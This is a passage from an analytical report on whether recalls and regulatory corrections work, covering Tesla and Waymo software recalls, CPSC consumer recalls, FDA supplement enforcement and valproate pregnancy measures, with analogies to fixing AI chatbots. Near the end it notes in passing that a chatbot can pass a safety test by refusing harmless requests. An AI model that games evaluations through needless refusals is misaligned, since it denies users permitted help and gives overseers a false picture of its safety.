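NHTSA opened a recall query on April 25, 2024, just over four months after the filing. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that had received the update. It also notes that part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. ChatGPT's parental controls have a similar weakness, because a teenager can unlink the accounts.

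The 20 crashes show that accidents continued, but not that they were as frequent as before. NHTSA gave no mileage for the updated cars and no matching count for the months before the update. The 1,000 crashes it had reviewed earlier can't serve as a baseline, because many of them turned out not to involve the defect. Even a perfect system for keeping drivers attentive would not prevent every crash among Autopilot users.

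NHTSA's own tests are stronger evidence because the regulator compared cars with and without the update. It could not find a difference in when the warnings began while the camera that watches the driver was obscured, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This suggests that the update did not make the car warn an inattentive driver any sooner in this condition. The tests don't show how the update performed when the camera had a clear view, or whether the other changes helped.

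In the query, NHTSA also asks why Tesla left later updates out of the recall when they seemed to address the same concerns. These updates may have made the cars safer, but they also make the recall harder to judge. If crashes fell later in 2024, it would be hard to tell whether the official remedy or a later update was responsible. The same would be true of any improvement to Waymo's cars after November 17. More than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

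### Reach without proof of adequacy

Waymo owns all the cars it recalled, so it had no owners to notify and updated every car within 12 days. Tesla's update had reached 90% of the recalled cars by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That left about 24,000 of 2 million cars without it. Both inquiries went ahead despite these high completion rates, because a car can have the new software and still pass a bus or fail to warn its driver. Tesla's figures may also overstate how many cars used the opt-in features, since it could count a car as repaired even if the owner had never switched the new setting on.

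Like these recalls, chatbot fixes reach widely but may not be adequate, and chatbot failures are much harder to count. Two people watching a video will nearly always agree on whether a car passed a bus with its stop arm out. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI disagreed much more often. But published counts can differ even for a clearly defined violation. Education Week reported nine violations in Atlanta in January 2026, while in November Reuters reported six, in a story that Claims Journal carried as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

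The cameras were also where the harm happened, so the district could check Waymo's assurances without asking the company for data. Most chatbot conversations are private, so usually only the company can search them for failures. Grok's public account on X is the closest equivalent to Austin's cameras.

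## Consumer product recalls: how many units are corrected and whether firms improve

When a company recalls a crib or a heater, it can't send a repair to every unit as Waymo and Tesla did with their cars, and most owners don't respond to the recall. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission found that companies had corrected about 65% of all units in cases it closed over four years, but only about 6% of the units that consumers already had. Neither figure counts products that people threw away, so these rates may understate how much danger the recalls removed. Studies have found that carmakers improve after recalls, although it is hard to separate learning from other explanations.

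### From the first report to closure

A company that makes, imports or sells a product must tell CPSC immediately if it has good reason to think the product has a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard". The federal regulation *16 CFR Part 1115* (2019) defines such a hazard as a substantial risk of injury to the public, judged by factors such as the number of defective units and the severity of the risk. CPSC also learns of hazards from hospitals and consumer complaints.

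In *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how CPSC handles product defects. CPSC opens a case, and its staff decide whether the defect creates a substantial hazard. They rate the hazard from class A, where death or grievous injury is likely, to class D, where the defect is too minor to count as a substantial hazard. CPSC then negotiates a corrective action plan with the company, monitors how the company carries it out, and closes the case. Under the Fast Track program, which began in 1995, a company that agrees to act quickly can skip the staff's decision about the hazard.

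Nearly all recalls are voluntary. CPSC can order one, but it generally has to hold a hearing first, and the company can then challenge the order in court. CPSC brought only six such cases between 2010 and 2020. Most took more than a year and one took almost seven, and the product can stay on sale during the case unless a court intervenes. CPSC can instead warn the public without the company's agreement. There were 305 recalls in 2024. That year CPSC also issued 63 warnings after companies refused a recall, up from 38 in 2023, according to Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home* (2025).

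The plan states how the company will notify buyers and what remedy it will offer, usually a refund, repair or replacement. If the company can contact nearly all buyers, it notifies them directly, and CPSC publishes a "recall alert" with limited distribution. Otherwise, CPSC and the company issue a press release and rely on owners seeing it.

After the announcement, the company files a monthly progress report. According to CPSC's *Monthly Progress Report System*, the form covers the number of units involved, corrections so far, new incidents and contacts with consumers. CPSC also runs effectiveness checks to see whether the company is following the plan. Its staff, or people working on its behalf, visit a shop, contact a consumer or look online. They might check that a retailer has taken the product off its shelves and put up a notice.

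CPSC closes the case when it decides the company has carried out the plan adequately. A company can do that even if most owners never respond, so closure doesn't mean the hazard is gone.

### Why 65% and 6% are both right

Carol Cave, then deputy director of CPSC's compliance office, presented the agency's figures at a July 2017 workshop (*Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts*, 2018). Her staff had analyzed 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2013 to 2016, all involving defects rather than violations of specific safety rules. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives the starting year as 2014.

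| Units counted | Correction rate |
|---|---|
| All units, including those in factories, warehouses and shops | 65% |
| Units with consumers | 6% |
| Units with consumers, direct notice to buyers | 50% |
| Units with consumers, press release | 6% |
| Units with consumers, price under $20 | 4% |
| Units with consumers, price of $10,000 or more | 32% |

The overall correction rate is much higher than the rate for products in homes because a company can easily stop a shipment or empty a warehouse. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 lamps, of which 660 are still in warehouses and shops and 340 are in homes. If it corrects 95% of the unsold lamps (627) and 6% of those in homes (about 20), its overall correction rate is 65%, yet about 320 uncorrected lamps are still in homes, where they could hurt someone today. Recalling unsold stock prevents future injuries, but a company could also get a high correction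 rate just because it had sold very few lamps.

The difference between direct notice and press releases is the most useful finding for a company planning a recall, but it probably overstates the effect of a letter or email. Companies tend to have contact details for owners who registered the product, bought it online or paid a lot for it, and these owners may be more likely to respond however they are notified.

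An older rule change for child car seats gives a better idea of the effect of registration. From 1993, manufacturers had to include a postage-paid registration card with each seat. Registration rose from 3% to an average of 27% in 1996–2000, and the repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8% to 21.5%, according to federal research cited in CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012). If nothing else changed, each additional 100 registered seats led to about 32 additional repairs. This effect is smaller than the 44-point gap in CPSC's table but still large.

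One large recall can also distort an average. For products costing $1,000 to $4,999, the consumer correction rate was 15%, but it would have been about 33% without one recall of about 1.6 million units. Personal care products had one of the best rates, around 30%, partly because they included two recalls of transmitters that people use to call for help in an emergency. Both companies knew their customers, who had an obvious reason to want a working device.

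More dangerous products didn't have higher correction rates. Cases in which CPSC's staff had formally found a substantial hazard had lower correction rates than Fast Track cases at every level of distribution. Speed could be one reason, since a company that acts early may still have more of its stock. In three of the cases that Cave's staff analyzed, people died after the recall was announced.

### Children's products recalled in 2022

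Kids In Danger, a nonprofit whose founders' son died in a recalled portable crib, found a higher correction rate for more recent recalls. Its *Recall Reality* (2024) reports that companies corrected an average of 22% of the units that consumers had. The overall correction rate was 43% or 46% (the report gives both).

CPSC's 6% and Kids In Danger's 22% cover different sets of recalls, so they don't show that recalls became nearly four times as effective after 2016. The 6% covers all kinds of defective products, while the 22% covers only children's products, and parents may take a warning more seriously than owners of other products would. The 22% also comes from a small and probably unrepresentative group of recalls. Kids In Danger requested records for 96 recalls and got usable data, covering at least nine months, for only 34.

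Another 23 recalls had records redacted under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which gives companies a say in what CPSC releases about their products. These recalls were also the largest on average, with 4.7 times as many units as those with usable data. For example, the public can see 17 months of reports on a recall of 84 mirror toys, but none on a recall of 2.2 million 4moms baby rockers. If small companies find it easier to contact their customers, the true correction rate for all 96 recalls is probably below 22%.

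Among the 34 recalls with usable data, the rates ranged from 0% for a brand of pajamas and a finger-skateboard ramp to 100% for a baby bottle. If Kids In Danger weighted each recall equally, a tiny recall with a 100% rate counted as much as one with hundreds of thousands of units.

### How a thrown-away product distorts the rate

Kids In Danger overestimates the share of the recalled products that remain with consumers, which it puts at 78%, because it assumes that everyone who didn't claim a remedy kept the product. Many people throw a cheap toy away instead of mailing it back for a few dollars. This protects the child just as well, but the company has no correction to report.

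A correction rate can understate a recall's effect. Suppose 1,000 families each bought a toy, and 400 had discarded it before the recall. Of the 600 toys still in use, owners return 60 for a refund, throw away 240 after hearing about the recall, and keep 300. The correction rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%, although the recall removed half of the toys still in use.

In its 2012 report, CPSC's staff tried to adjust for part of this problem. They studied 32 recalls of cribs and strollers, with more than 13 million units sold. Based on how long families use these products and how often they pass them on, the staff estimated that only 6.3 million were still in use when the recalls began. Counting only those units raised the average correction rate from 15% to 20%. Using the totals would have doubled the rate, so the staff probably averaged the rates of individual recalls, which gives a small recall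 as much weight as a large one. The 20% still doesn't count families who threw the product away because of the recall.

A defective crib that is no longer in use can still endanger another baby years later. The staff estimated that families pass on or resell about 37% of cribs.

The correction rate can also overstate how many units were fixed, because it counts a unit as corrected when someone requests a repair kit, even if they never install it. All 32 recalls offered a kit, and Cave explained that CPSC knows how many people requested one but not how many installed it.

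Counting only closed cases may also have raised the 2013–2016 figures. At the workshop, Nancy Cowles of Kids In Danger pointed out that recalls with a poor response were more likely to remain open and so be left out of the analysis. Cave replied that those cases would eventually close, but agreed that the ones still open might be the troubled ones.

### GAO's criticism and CPSC's response

CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness* defines an effective recall as one that improves safety, including by reducing the hazard, informing consumers and encouraging them to act. GAO objected in 2020 that CPSC's only performance measure was the correction rate. By that measure, a recall of a fast-food toy would look like a failure even if the company alerted every owner and they all threw the toy away.

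The correction rate also depends on the companies' own progress reports, which were often missing. For defect recalls that closed between February 2016 and May 2020, only 61% of companies had filed more than 75% of their reports, and a quarter had filed fewer than half. In one case, CPSC received no news of a recall for ten months, then got a single report covering the whole period. CPSC's system alerted individual staff members to late reports, but nobody tracked the problem across all recalls.

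CPSC could use effectiveness checks to verify what companies reported, but it made few of them. GAO found an average of 8.57 per recall, and the number had little to do with risk. CPSC made no checks on a recall of 317,282 units with 27 reported injuries, but made 25 on a recall of 25,602 units with no reported injuries. GAO chose these examples to show the inconsistency, so they aren't typical, but it found no written explanation for the number of checks in the cases it reviewed.

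CPSC has since acted on all five of GAO's recommendations, according to the GAO page that tracks them. In January 2021 it issued guidance that bases the number of checks on the hazard and the number of units and sellers involved. In April 2022 it began producing a monthly list of overdue progress reports, and it later set deadlines for following up with companies. It also introduced priority levels for new cases and a monthly review of urgent cases open for 180 days or more.

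Record-keeping seems to have improved. Kids In Danger got usable data for 36% of the 2022 recalls, almost four times the share in its first review, which covered 2016. Six of the 2022 recalls had overall correction rates above 80%, while none of the 2021 recalls it could analyze had exceeded 34%. But Kids In Danger acknowledges that companies with good results may have failed to file complete reports before.

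CPSC has struggled to find a better measure than the correction rate. It first considered injuries and deaths after a recall, which would be the closest equivalent to recurrence. In 2022 it decided that the data couldn't support such a measure, because it often wasn't clear whether an incident involved the hazard that had led to the recall. In 2023 it said it would instead divide the number of visits to each company's recall webpage by the number of recalled units. This could show whether people had heard about a recall, but one person might visit several times, and a visitor might keep using the product.

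Even good incident data would need careful interpretation. At the 2017 workshop, a representative of the retailer Target said her company considered a recall effective if no further incidents followed. Cowles replied that some recalls begin before anyone has been hurt, and that a child can die five or ten years after a recall that seemed successful.

### The Rock 'n Play sleeper

Fisher-Price, a Mattel brand, began selling the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for infants, in 2009. Some babies died after rolling onto their side or stomach while unrestrained. On April 12, 2019, after more than 30 reported deaths, Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million units (CPSC, *Fisher-Price Recalls Rock 'n Play Sleepers Due to Reports of Deaths*, 2019).

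The notice described the remedy as a refund, but only people who had owned the sleeper for six months or less could get their money back. Everyone else was offered a voucher whose value depended on the sleeper's age. In *KID's Statement on the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play Sleeper Recall* (2019), Kids In Danger reported that these terms were in small print four clicks away from CPSC's announcement and warned that they would discourage people from taking part in the recall.

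A CPSC commissioner later blamed the same terms in CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock 'n Play as Tragedies Mount* (2023). According to the commissioner, a full refund required a receipt, and the remedy would take three to four months to arrive, by which time many babies would have outgrown the sleeper. The commissioner had thrown away their own Rock 'n Play rather than accept a voucher, so the recall's correction rate omits at least one household that had disposed of the sleeper.

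The terms don't explain everything, because some people never heard about the recall. Consumer Reports found that, months afterwards, about one in ten day care facilities had used a Rock 'n Play or another recalled sleeper, and many didn't know about the recalls (described in Grassullo, 2019, *Some Day Cares Still Use Recalled Fisher Price Rock 'N Play Sleepers*).

Mattel later said it had accounted for only 9.5% of the sleepers, so more than 4 million could still be in use (KJRH's *Consumer Reports more inclined sleeper deaths*). The number actually in use must be much lower, because Mattel had sold them over almost ten years and each baby uses one only briefly. The commissioner wrote that section 6(b) prevented CPSC from telling the public how many were still in homes.

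CPSC and Fisher-Price announced the recall again on January 9, 2023. By then there had been reports of about 100 deaths in the sleepers. About 70 of these reports came in after the first announcement, but the number of babies known to have died after it was "at least 8", according to CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock 'n Play Sleepers* (2023). Fisher-Price said it couldn't confirm the circumstances or the product in some of the reports.

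These figures imply that deaths fell from nearly ten a year while the sleeper was on sale to about two a year after the recall. Some of that decline would have happened even if no owner had responded, because Fisher-Price had stopped selling the sleeper and babies were outgrowing the old ones. The later figure may also rise, since many of the earlier deaths were not reported to CPSC until years later. The recall probably saved lives, but the 9.5% figure and the eight deaths are not enough to estimate how many.

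The remedy would have worked for anyone who used it, because it removed the sleeper from the house. In the terms used for chatbot fixes, the recall had high adequacy but poor reach. The second announcement only partly addressed the poor reach, because it reminded people of the danger but still offered a "refund or voucher".

The US has since banned the sale of inclined infant sleepers, through a CPSC rule and a 2022 law, but the ban does not remove sleepers that families already own. Millions may still be in homes, according to Consumer Reports' *Fisher-Price and Kids2 have failed to get dangerous sleepers out*.

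### Whether companies improve after a recall

In *Commissioner Trumka Warns That Fisher-Price's Snuga Recall Is Not Good Enough*, Trumka (2024) argues that Fisher-Price learned little from the Rock 'n Play about how to run recalls. Like the Rock 'n Play recall, its 2021 recall of another infant product, the Rock 'n Glide Soother, didn't offer everyone a full refund. In October 2024, the company recalled parts of its Snuga Swing and offered owners $25 to remove them, though the swing had cost about $160.

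The Snuga recall may also have been inadequate in a way that the Rock 'n Play recall was not. Even without the recalled parts, the swing was unsafe for sleep. The recall notice included a warning about this, but Trumka doubted that it would stop tired parents from letting babies sleep in the swing. An owner who followed every instruction would therefore count as a correction while keeping a product that could still be dangerous. Trumka was one commissioner giving a personal view of one company, but the terms of these recalls support the criticism.

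Companies say they try to learn from recalls. Kitty Pilarz of Mattel told the 2017 workshop that Mattel's recall process includes asking what to change, such as internal testing, to prevent the same problem from recurring. The correction rate can't show whether such changes work, because it covers only products the company has already sold.

Carmakers are easier to study because regulators keep long records of their recalls. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) found that carmakers had fewer mandated recalls later if their earlier recalls had been voluntary rather than mandated. One explanation is that companies investigate a problem more thoroughly when they choose to act than when they are ordered to.

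This result doesn't prove that regulators should leave companies alone. Carmakers that recall voluntarily may already have had better engineers or managers. They may also have learned to announce recalls before the regulator demands them, which would reduce mandated recalls even if their cars had just as many defects. And some companies may volunteer only because they know the regulator could force them.

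Kalaignanam and colleagues (2013) found in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* that larger recalls were followed by fewer injuries and fewer recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable. The drop in injuries is better evidence of learning than a drop in mandated recalls alone, because a company can't reduce injuries just by changing when it announces a recall. But recalls don't happen at random, and a carmaker that has an unusually bad year will often do better the next year even if it has learned nothing.

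## Drugs and supplements: checking corrections and finding repeat violations

Drug regulators and outside researchers sometimes check whether a correction worked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) won't formally close a warning letter just because a company says it has fixed the problem. Researchers who bought dietary supplements long after a recall found banned drugs in two-thirds of them. European regulators measured the effect of new warnings about valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm unborn children. They decided the effect was too small and imposed stricter rules. In most of the countries studied, fewer women then became pregnant while taking the drug, although doctors and patients often didn't follow the rules.

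### From inspection to close-out

When FDA inspectors find problems at a factory, they list them on Form 483, and the company usually replies with its plans. If the violations are serious enough that they might lead to enforcement action, FDA can send a warning letter. FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) calls these letters the agency's main way of getting companies to comply voluntarily. They are advisory and don't commit FDA to further action. The company usually has 15 working days to respond. According to the Food and Drug Law Institute's review *Inside Warning Letters* (2025), its response could include an analysis of the root cause, a list of corrections and a way to verify that they work.

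FDA usually doesn't send a letter if a company has already fixed a violation and FDA agrees that the correction is adequate, but a promise to fix it generally isn't enough. When FDA staff judge a company's plans, they consider whether the company has let violations recur before, whether the correction covers related products, and whether the company will monitor the results.

FDA inspectors spent a week at Spa de Soleil, a drug manufacturer, in January 2026, and the company replied on February 6. In its July warning letter, *Spa de Soleil Inc* (2026), FDA called the reply inadequate because it lacked supporting documents or adequate evidence of corrections.

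If the response to a warning letter looks adequate, FDA staff verify that the company has done what it said, usually through a follow-up inspection, though detailed documents or other reliable information can be enough. FDA can then issue a close-out letter, its formal finding that the company has dealt with the violations. It won't issue the letter based on "representations that some action will or has been taken", only after the corrections have been made and verified. It also won't issue the letter if it finds other significant violations while checking. A similar rule would be useful for chatbots, because fixing one fault can cause another.

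FDA is especially cautious about companies that sell through websites. A seller can delete an illegal health claim in minutes and restore it just as quickly, and a developer can reverse a change to a chatbot's system prompt just as easily. FDA may therefore refuse to close a case based only on changes to a website, and it looks for evidence of sustained compliance.

If an inspection after a close-out letter shows that the corrections were inadequate or didn't last, FDA treats the violations as serious and may act without further warning. The agency posts warning letters and close-outs online, but the share of letters it has closed would be a poor measure of how often corrections work. FDA doesn't issue close-outs to companies that have gone out of business or for violations that by their nature can't be corrected, so a letter without a close-out may not mean that the violation continues.

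### Effectiveness checks and medical devices

FDA's recall rules also provide for effectiveness checks, in which the recalling company contacts the businesses it supplied, such as wholesalers, pharmacies and hospitals, to confirm that they received the recall notice and acted on it. Depending on the recall, the company may have to check all of them, 10%, 2% or none. In the terms used for chatbot fixes, the checks measure reach. Like CPSC's, they don't test whether a repair works, so they can show that a hospital has stopped using a faulty pump but not that the repaired pump is safe.

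Makers of medical devices have a separate duty to check that their corrections are adequate. On February 2, 2026, FDA replaced much of its own quality rule for devices with an international standard, ISO 13485. Under the standard, a manufacturer that finds a fault has to determine the cause, correct it without undue delay, verify that the correction doesn't make the device less safe or stop it from meeting legal requirements, and then review whether the correction was effective. The old rule also required manufacturers to verify or validate their corrections.

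If a software fault makes an infusion pump deliver too much of a drug, the manufacturer has to do more than install new software on every pump. It also has to check that the overdoses have stopped and that the update hasn't caused another problem, such as disabling an alarm. The manufacturer does these checks itself, but it has to keep records that FDA inspectors can examine. By contrast, when OpenAI reports that a fix has reduced harmful answers, outsiders usually see only the summary.

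### Buying recalled supplements again

Dietary supplements are a good test of what happens when enforcement is weak. Companies in the United States can sell them without FDA approval, and some secretly add prescription drugs to make them work. A recall is supposed to remove such a product from sale, and anyone can check whether it did by trying to buy the product again.

Pieter Cohen of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested recalled supplements for banned drugs in a 2014 study in JAMA, a medical journal. The FDA had recalled at least 274 supplements from 2009 to 2012. The researchers bought 27 that were still on sale in identical packaging, on average 34 months after the recall. Two-thirds contained at least one banned drug. Most of the 27 contained the same ingredient that led to the recall, and some contained additional drugs, according to The New York Times' *Dangerous Dietary Supplements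 Return to Store Shelves* (2014).

The two-thirds figure covers only recalled products that were still on sale, so it isn't the failure rate for all recalls. The 18 contaminated products were about 7% of the 274 recalled. The true failure rate is probably higher, since the study also excluded anything sold with a changed label or name. Cohen estimated that 25 to 30% of recalled products were still available. If two-thirds of those contained banned drugs, they would make up 17 to 20% of all recalled products.

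The Council for Responsible Nutrition (CRN), a trade group for supplement makers, said the study "grossly misrepresents" the extent of the problem and understates the success of recalls when FDA enforces the law properly. The criticism is fair if readers take the two-thirds figure to cover all recalled supplements. But CRN (2014) also said that adulterated products remaining on the market showed a weakness in enforcement.

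The FDA blamed a fragmented supply chain, in which dozens of distributors may sell a product made by an unknown company overseas. That makes enforcement harder, but it can't be the whole explanation, because 13 of the 20 supplements in the study that were made in the United States contained banned ingredients.

Newer retests have found similar results. A study published in 2018 tested 12 supplements bought in 2017 for four stimulants that FDA had targeted in public notices between 2013 and 2016. Nine contained at least one of the stimulants, and six contained two or more, according to New Hope Network.

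A 2022 study, also in JAMA, followed 31 products named in FDA warning letters because they contained one of three illegal stimulants. Carome (2022) points out in *Outrage of the Month* that manufacturers had recalled only one of them. Nine were still for sale online an average of six years after the letters. Five of the nine contained illegal stimulants, but only two contained the one that FDA had named. A retest that looked only for the original stimulant would have passed three products that still contained an illegal one. Similarly, companies that retest a chatbot with only the prompts that first caused trouble could miss harmful behavior that other prompts trigger.

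For a rough comparison, *Presence and Quantity of Botanical Ingredients With Purported Performance-Enhancing Properties* reports prohibited ingredients in 12% of the sports supplements tested. In the other study, the rate was 56% among the nine products that had stayed on sale after a warning letter. Both studies were small and looked for different ingredients, but a past warning seems to signal continuing danger.

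### Why official records show fewer repeats

FDA's own records suggest that repeat violations are much rarer. Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*, studied the agency's warnings about contaminated supplements from 2007 to 2016. To avoid counting one investigation twice, they counted repeat warnings about a product only if the warnings were at least six months apart. The warnings they counted covered 746 distinct products. FDA had warned about 26 of these products twice and two of them three times, or 3.8% in total.

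This low figure mostly reflects how rarely anyone checks for repeat violations. FDA can test only some of the products on the market, and a product it never retests can't appear in its records as a repeat. Cohen's team, by contrast, searched for recalled products and tested every one it bought. AI incident databases have the same weakness as FDA's records.

FDA caught 28 products more than once, and its later warnings listed new drugs in 19 of them. FDA often doesn't know whom to hold responsible. From 2012 to 2016, its warnings named no company for 69% of the contaminated products. In both 2015 and 2016, FDA issued only a public notification for more than 80% of the products, with no voluntary recall.

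Cohen thinks FDA could do much more with the powers it has. In a commentary on Tucker and colleagues' study, he compared the agency's handling of these products to a dereliction of duty and pointed to tools such as mandatory recalls and seizures, according to RAPS (2018), a professional society for regulatory specialists. The retests support at least part of his criticism, because some of the products were still for sale online years after FDA had identified them and warned about them.

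### Valproate and the warnings of 2014

The regulation of valproate is probably the closest match to a behavioral fix for a chatbot. The drug is used to treat epilepsy and bipolar disorder and, in some countries, to prevent migraines. About 10% of children exposed to it in the womb have malformations, and up to 30 to 40% have developmental delays. Regulators couldn't fix the drug, and withdrawing it would have harmed patients who had no good alternative, so they had to change what doctors and patients did.

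In 2014 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended that doctors not prescribe valproate to girls, or to women who could become pregnant, unless other treatments had failed or the patient couldn't tolerate them. Women who did need it were supposed to use effective contraception. The measures consisted mainly of information: a letter to health professionals, a guide for prescribers, a booklet for patients, and a form on which patients acknowledged the risk.

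The companies that sell valproate had to study whether the risk minimisation measures worked. *Effectiveness of risk minimisation measures for valproate* (Toussi, Shlaen and colleagues, 2020) compared prescriptions before and after the measures in five countries. The main test was whether more patients had tried another drug before starting valproate. The share rose from 81.1% to 84.5% in Sweden and from 66.4% to 72.4% in the UK, stayed about the same in Germany and Spain, and fell from 48.7% to 40.6% in France. The researchers, some of whom worked for the manufacturers, concluded that the measures had "limited effectiveness" on this test.

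This test was imperfect because the share can stay the same even if doctors start far fewer women on the drug. In the UK data, new prescriptions for women aged 13 to 49 fell by 54%, although some of that drop may have come from medical practices leaving the database. Pregnancies exposed to valproate also became less common in Sweden and the UK, the two countries with the best pregnancy data.

But the share of pregnancies exposed to the drug hardly changed in the UK, from 49% to 48%, and rose in Sweden, from 45% to 55%. The number of exposed pregnancies fell because the women in the study had fewer pregnancies overall. More of them may have used contraception, as the warnings advised, but there is little sign that women were switching to another drug before they conceived.

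By 2017 France had asked for another review of valproate. *Latest clinical recommendations on valproate use for migraine prophylaxis* reports that surveys of health professionals showed their knowledge and practices could be improved. In 2018 an EMA committee found that many patients still hadn't heard about the risks and that doctors weren't following the prescribing conditions, especially for bipolar disorder.

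### The pregnancy prevention programme

The 2018 rules went beyond providing information and barred doctors from prescribing valproate to women who could become pregnant unless the patient was in a pregnancy prevention programme. The programme included pregnancy tests before and during treatment, counselling, effective contraception throughout, and a yearly review by a specialist. The rules also added a visual warning to the packaging.

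In *Impact of 2018 EU Risk Minimisation Measures and Revised Pregnancy Prevention Programme* (2023), Abtahi, Pajouheshnia and colleagues examined records of 69,533 female valproate users in five countries or regions. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change and compares it with what happened afterwards. This is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because use of the drug was already falling.

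By this method, the share of women taking valproate fell by 11.3% in Spain, 7.7% in Tuscany and 5.9% in the UK. The 3.3% drop in the Netherlands was not statistically significant. The number of women starting the drug didn't fall any faster than before, and women already taking it didn't switch to alternatives more often. Fewer than a quarter of prescriptions coincided with recorded contraception, and only the Netherlands improved on this. Abtahi and colleagues concluded that the new rules had a "small impact" on use.

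The manufacturers' own follow-up found a larger drop in France. *A drug utilisation study extension (DUS ext.) of valproate and related substances* (Arnaud, 2025) reports that the number of women taking valproate there fell by 32%, from 82,178 in the three years before the programme was in place to 55,675 in the three years after. The study didn't subtract the existing trend, so part of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

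The table shows the studies' estimates of how often women became pregnant while taking valproate. The first three rows give pregnancies per 1,000 years of treatment or observation, with the French rate converted from months. The other rows give pregnancies per 1,000 users and aren't comparable with the first three.

| Measures | Place | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 warnings | Sweden | 9.5 | 8.0 | −16% |
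| 2014 warnings | UK | 16.9 | 10.9 | −36% |
| 2018 programme | France | 10.9 | 7.1 | −35% |
| 2018 programme | Tuscany | 0.70 | 0.27 | −61% |
| 2018 programme | Spain | 0.48 | 0.13 | −73% |
| 2018 programme | Netherlands | 0.34 | 0.00 | −100% |
| 2018 programme | UK | 1.13 | 5.07 | +349% |

The large UK increase after 2018 is hard to reconcile with other British data. In Scotland, 75 pregnancies conceived between April 2018 and September 2023 were exposed to valproate, but only one of them began in the last six months of that period, according to Alliance Scotland's *Anti Seizure Medications in Pregnancy Summary* (2024). That count could rise as more pregnancies enter the records, but the Scottish figures don't look like those of a problem that had become more than four times as common.

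### Better results without much compliance

The French results are the most informative because Arnaud measured both the outcome and the steps that were supposed to produce it. The rate of exposed pregnancies per month of treatment fell by about a third, and so did the number of users. If total time on the drug fell in proportion to the number of users, the number of exposed pregnancies would have fallen by about 56%.

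Yet doctors and patients followed the programme only slightly more than before:

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly specialist visit, continuing users | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Contraception for at least 80% of treatment, continuing users | 38.3% | 39.5% |
| Treatment started by a specialist, new users | 38.1% | 44.3% |
| Laboratory pregnancy test before starting, new users | 6.6% | 9.0% |
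| All four measured steps, new users | 0.8% | 1.4% |

The figures in the last two rows are low partly because the databases miss things such as urine tests done at home and, probably, some contraception. *Secular Trends in the Use of Valproate-Containing Medicines in Women of Childbearing* (Bellas, Català and colleagues, 2025) found recorded hormonal contraception among only 1.5% of new users in Germany and 21.9% in the UK. It suggests that differences in how countries pay for contraceptives explain part of the gap. But missing records can't explain why the French figures barely moved, unless the records also became less complete.

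Among new valproate users in France, about 53% of exposed pregnancies had already begun when the woman started the drug, and this share didn't change after 2018. A pregnancy test before the first prescription is supposed to prevent this.

It is therefore unclear why exposed pregnancies became less common. Doctors may have talked to women about the risks without this being recorded in the data. Women who wanted children may have stopped the drug earlier, or had fewer pregnancies for unrelated reasons such as the pandemic, which probably overlapped with the later period. A regulator that had measured only pregnancies might have concluded that the programme was working as designed, even though compliance data alone might have suggested that it had failed.

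In the UK database that Bellas and colleagues studied, new valproate use fell from 287 per 100,000 women per year in 2010 to 37 in 2019. The decline began before the first round of measures and spanned both rounds, which makes it even harder to credit any one measure.

British regulators weren't satisfied with the 2018 programme either. After a review prompted by concerns that doctors weren't following the rules consistently, their advisers called for a further check involving two specialists, according to a notice from the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, titled *Valproate reminder of current Pregnancy Prevention Programme requirements*. England had set a target of halving the number of women and girls on valproate by the end of 2023. By September 2024 the number had fallen by only 45%, Medical Brief reports. A year later the fall was still just short of half, from 27,450 in April 2018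 to 13,910, according to NHS England's *[MI] Medicines and Pregnancy Registry*.

The registry also shows that 1,797 women who had been prescribed valproate at some point conceived between April 2018 and September 2025, and that 366 of them had a prescription for it in a month when they were pregnant. Some women can't control their seizures with anything else, so the ideal number of prescriptions isn't zero, and NHS England warns patients not to stop the drug without talking to a doctor. A target based only on reducing use could push doctors to take valproate away from women who need it, much as a chatbot can pass a safety test by refusing harmless requests.

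### Repeat violations by large drug companies

A correction can also fail when a company settles one case and then breaks similar rules with another product. *Financial Penalties Imposed on Large Pharmaceutical Firms for Illegal Activities* (Arnold, Stewart and Beck, 2020) examined 26 large drug companies from 2003 to 2016 and found that 22 had paid penalties in the United States for offenses such as overcharging government programs, paying kickbacks and marketing drugs for unapproved uses. The penalties totaled about $33 billion, and 11 companies paid 88% of that.

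Settlements often come with a corporate integrity agreement, a contract with the inspector general of the US health department that usually lasts five years. The company agrees to train staff, hire outside reviewers and report regularly. In return, the inspector general agrees not to bar it from government health programs, a penalty that would ruin most drug companies.

Pfizer signed several of these agreements. In 2002 it paid $49 million to settle allegations about rebates for its cholesterol drug Lipitor. In 2004 it paid $430 million over the marketing of Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, for unapproved uses. Most of the conduct in both cases began at Warner-Lambert, which Pfizer bought in 2000. In 2009 Pfizer paid $2.3 billion, mainly over the marketing of the painkiller Bextra, and signed another agreement. Its sales staff promoted Bextra for unapproved uses while Pfizer was negotiating the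 Neurontin settlement, and they continued after it signed. In 2018 Pfizer paid almost $24 million over allegations that it had used a charity to cover patients' costs for its own drugs, and it signed another agreement.

The Bextra case is strong evidence that the 2004 agreement didn't immediately stop the kind of marketing that had led to it. The 2018 case is weaker evidence of recurrence, because paying patients' costs through a charity is a different offense from promoting unapproved uses. Counting every settlement as a repeat would exaggerate the problem, just as treating Grok's political posts and sexualized images as one fault would.

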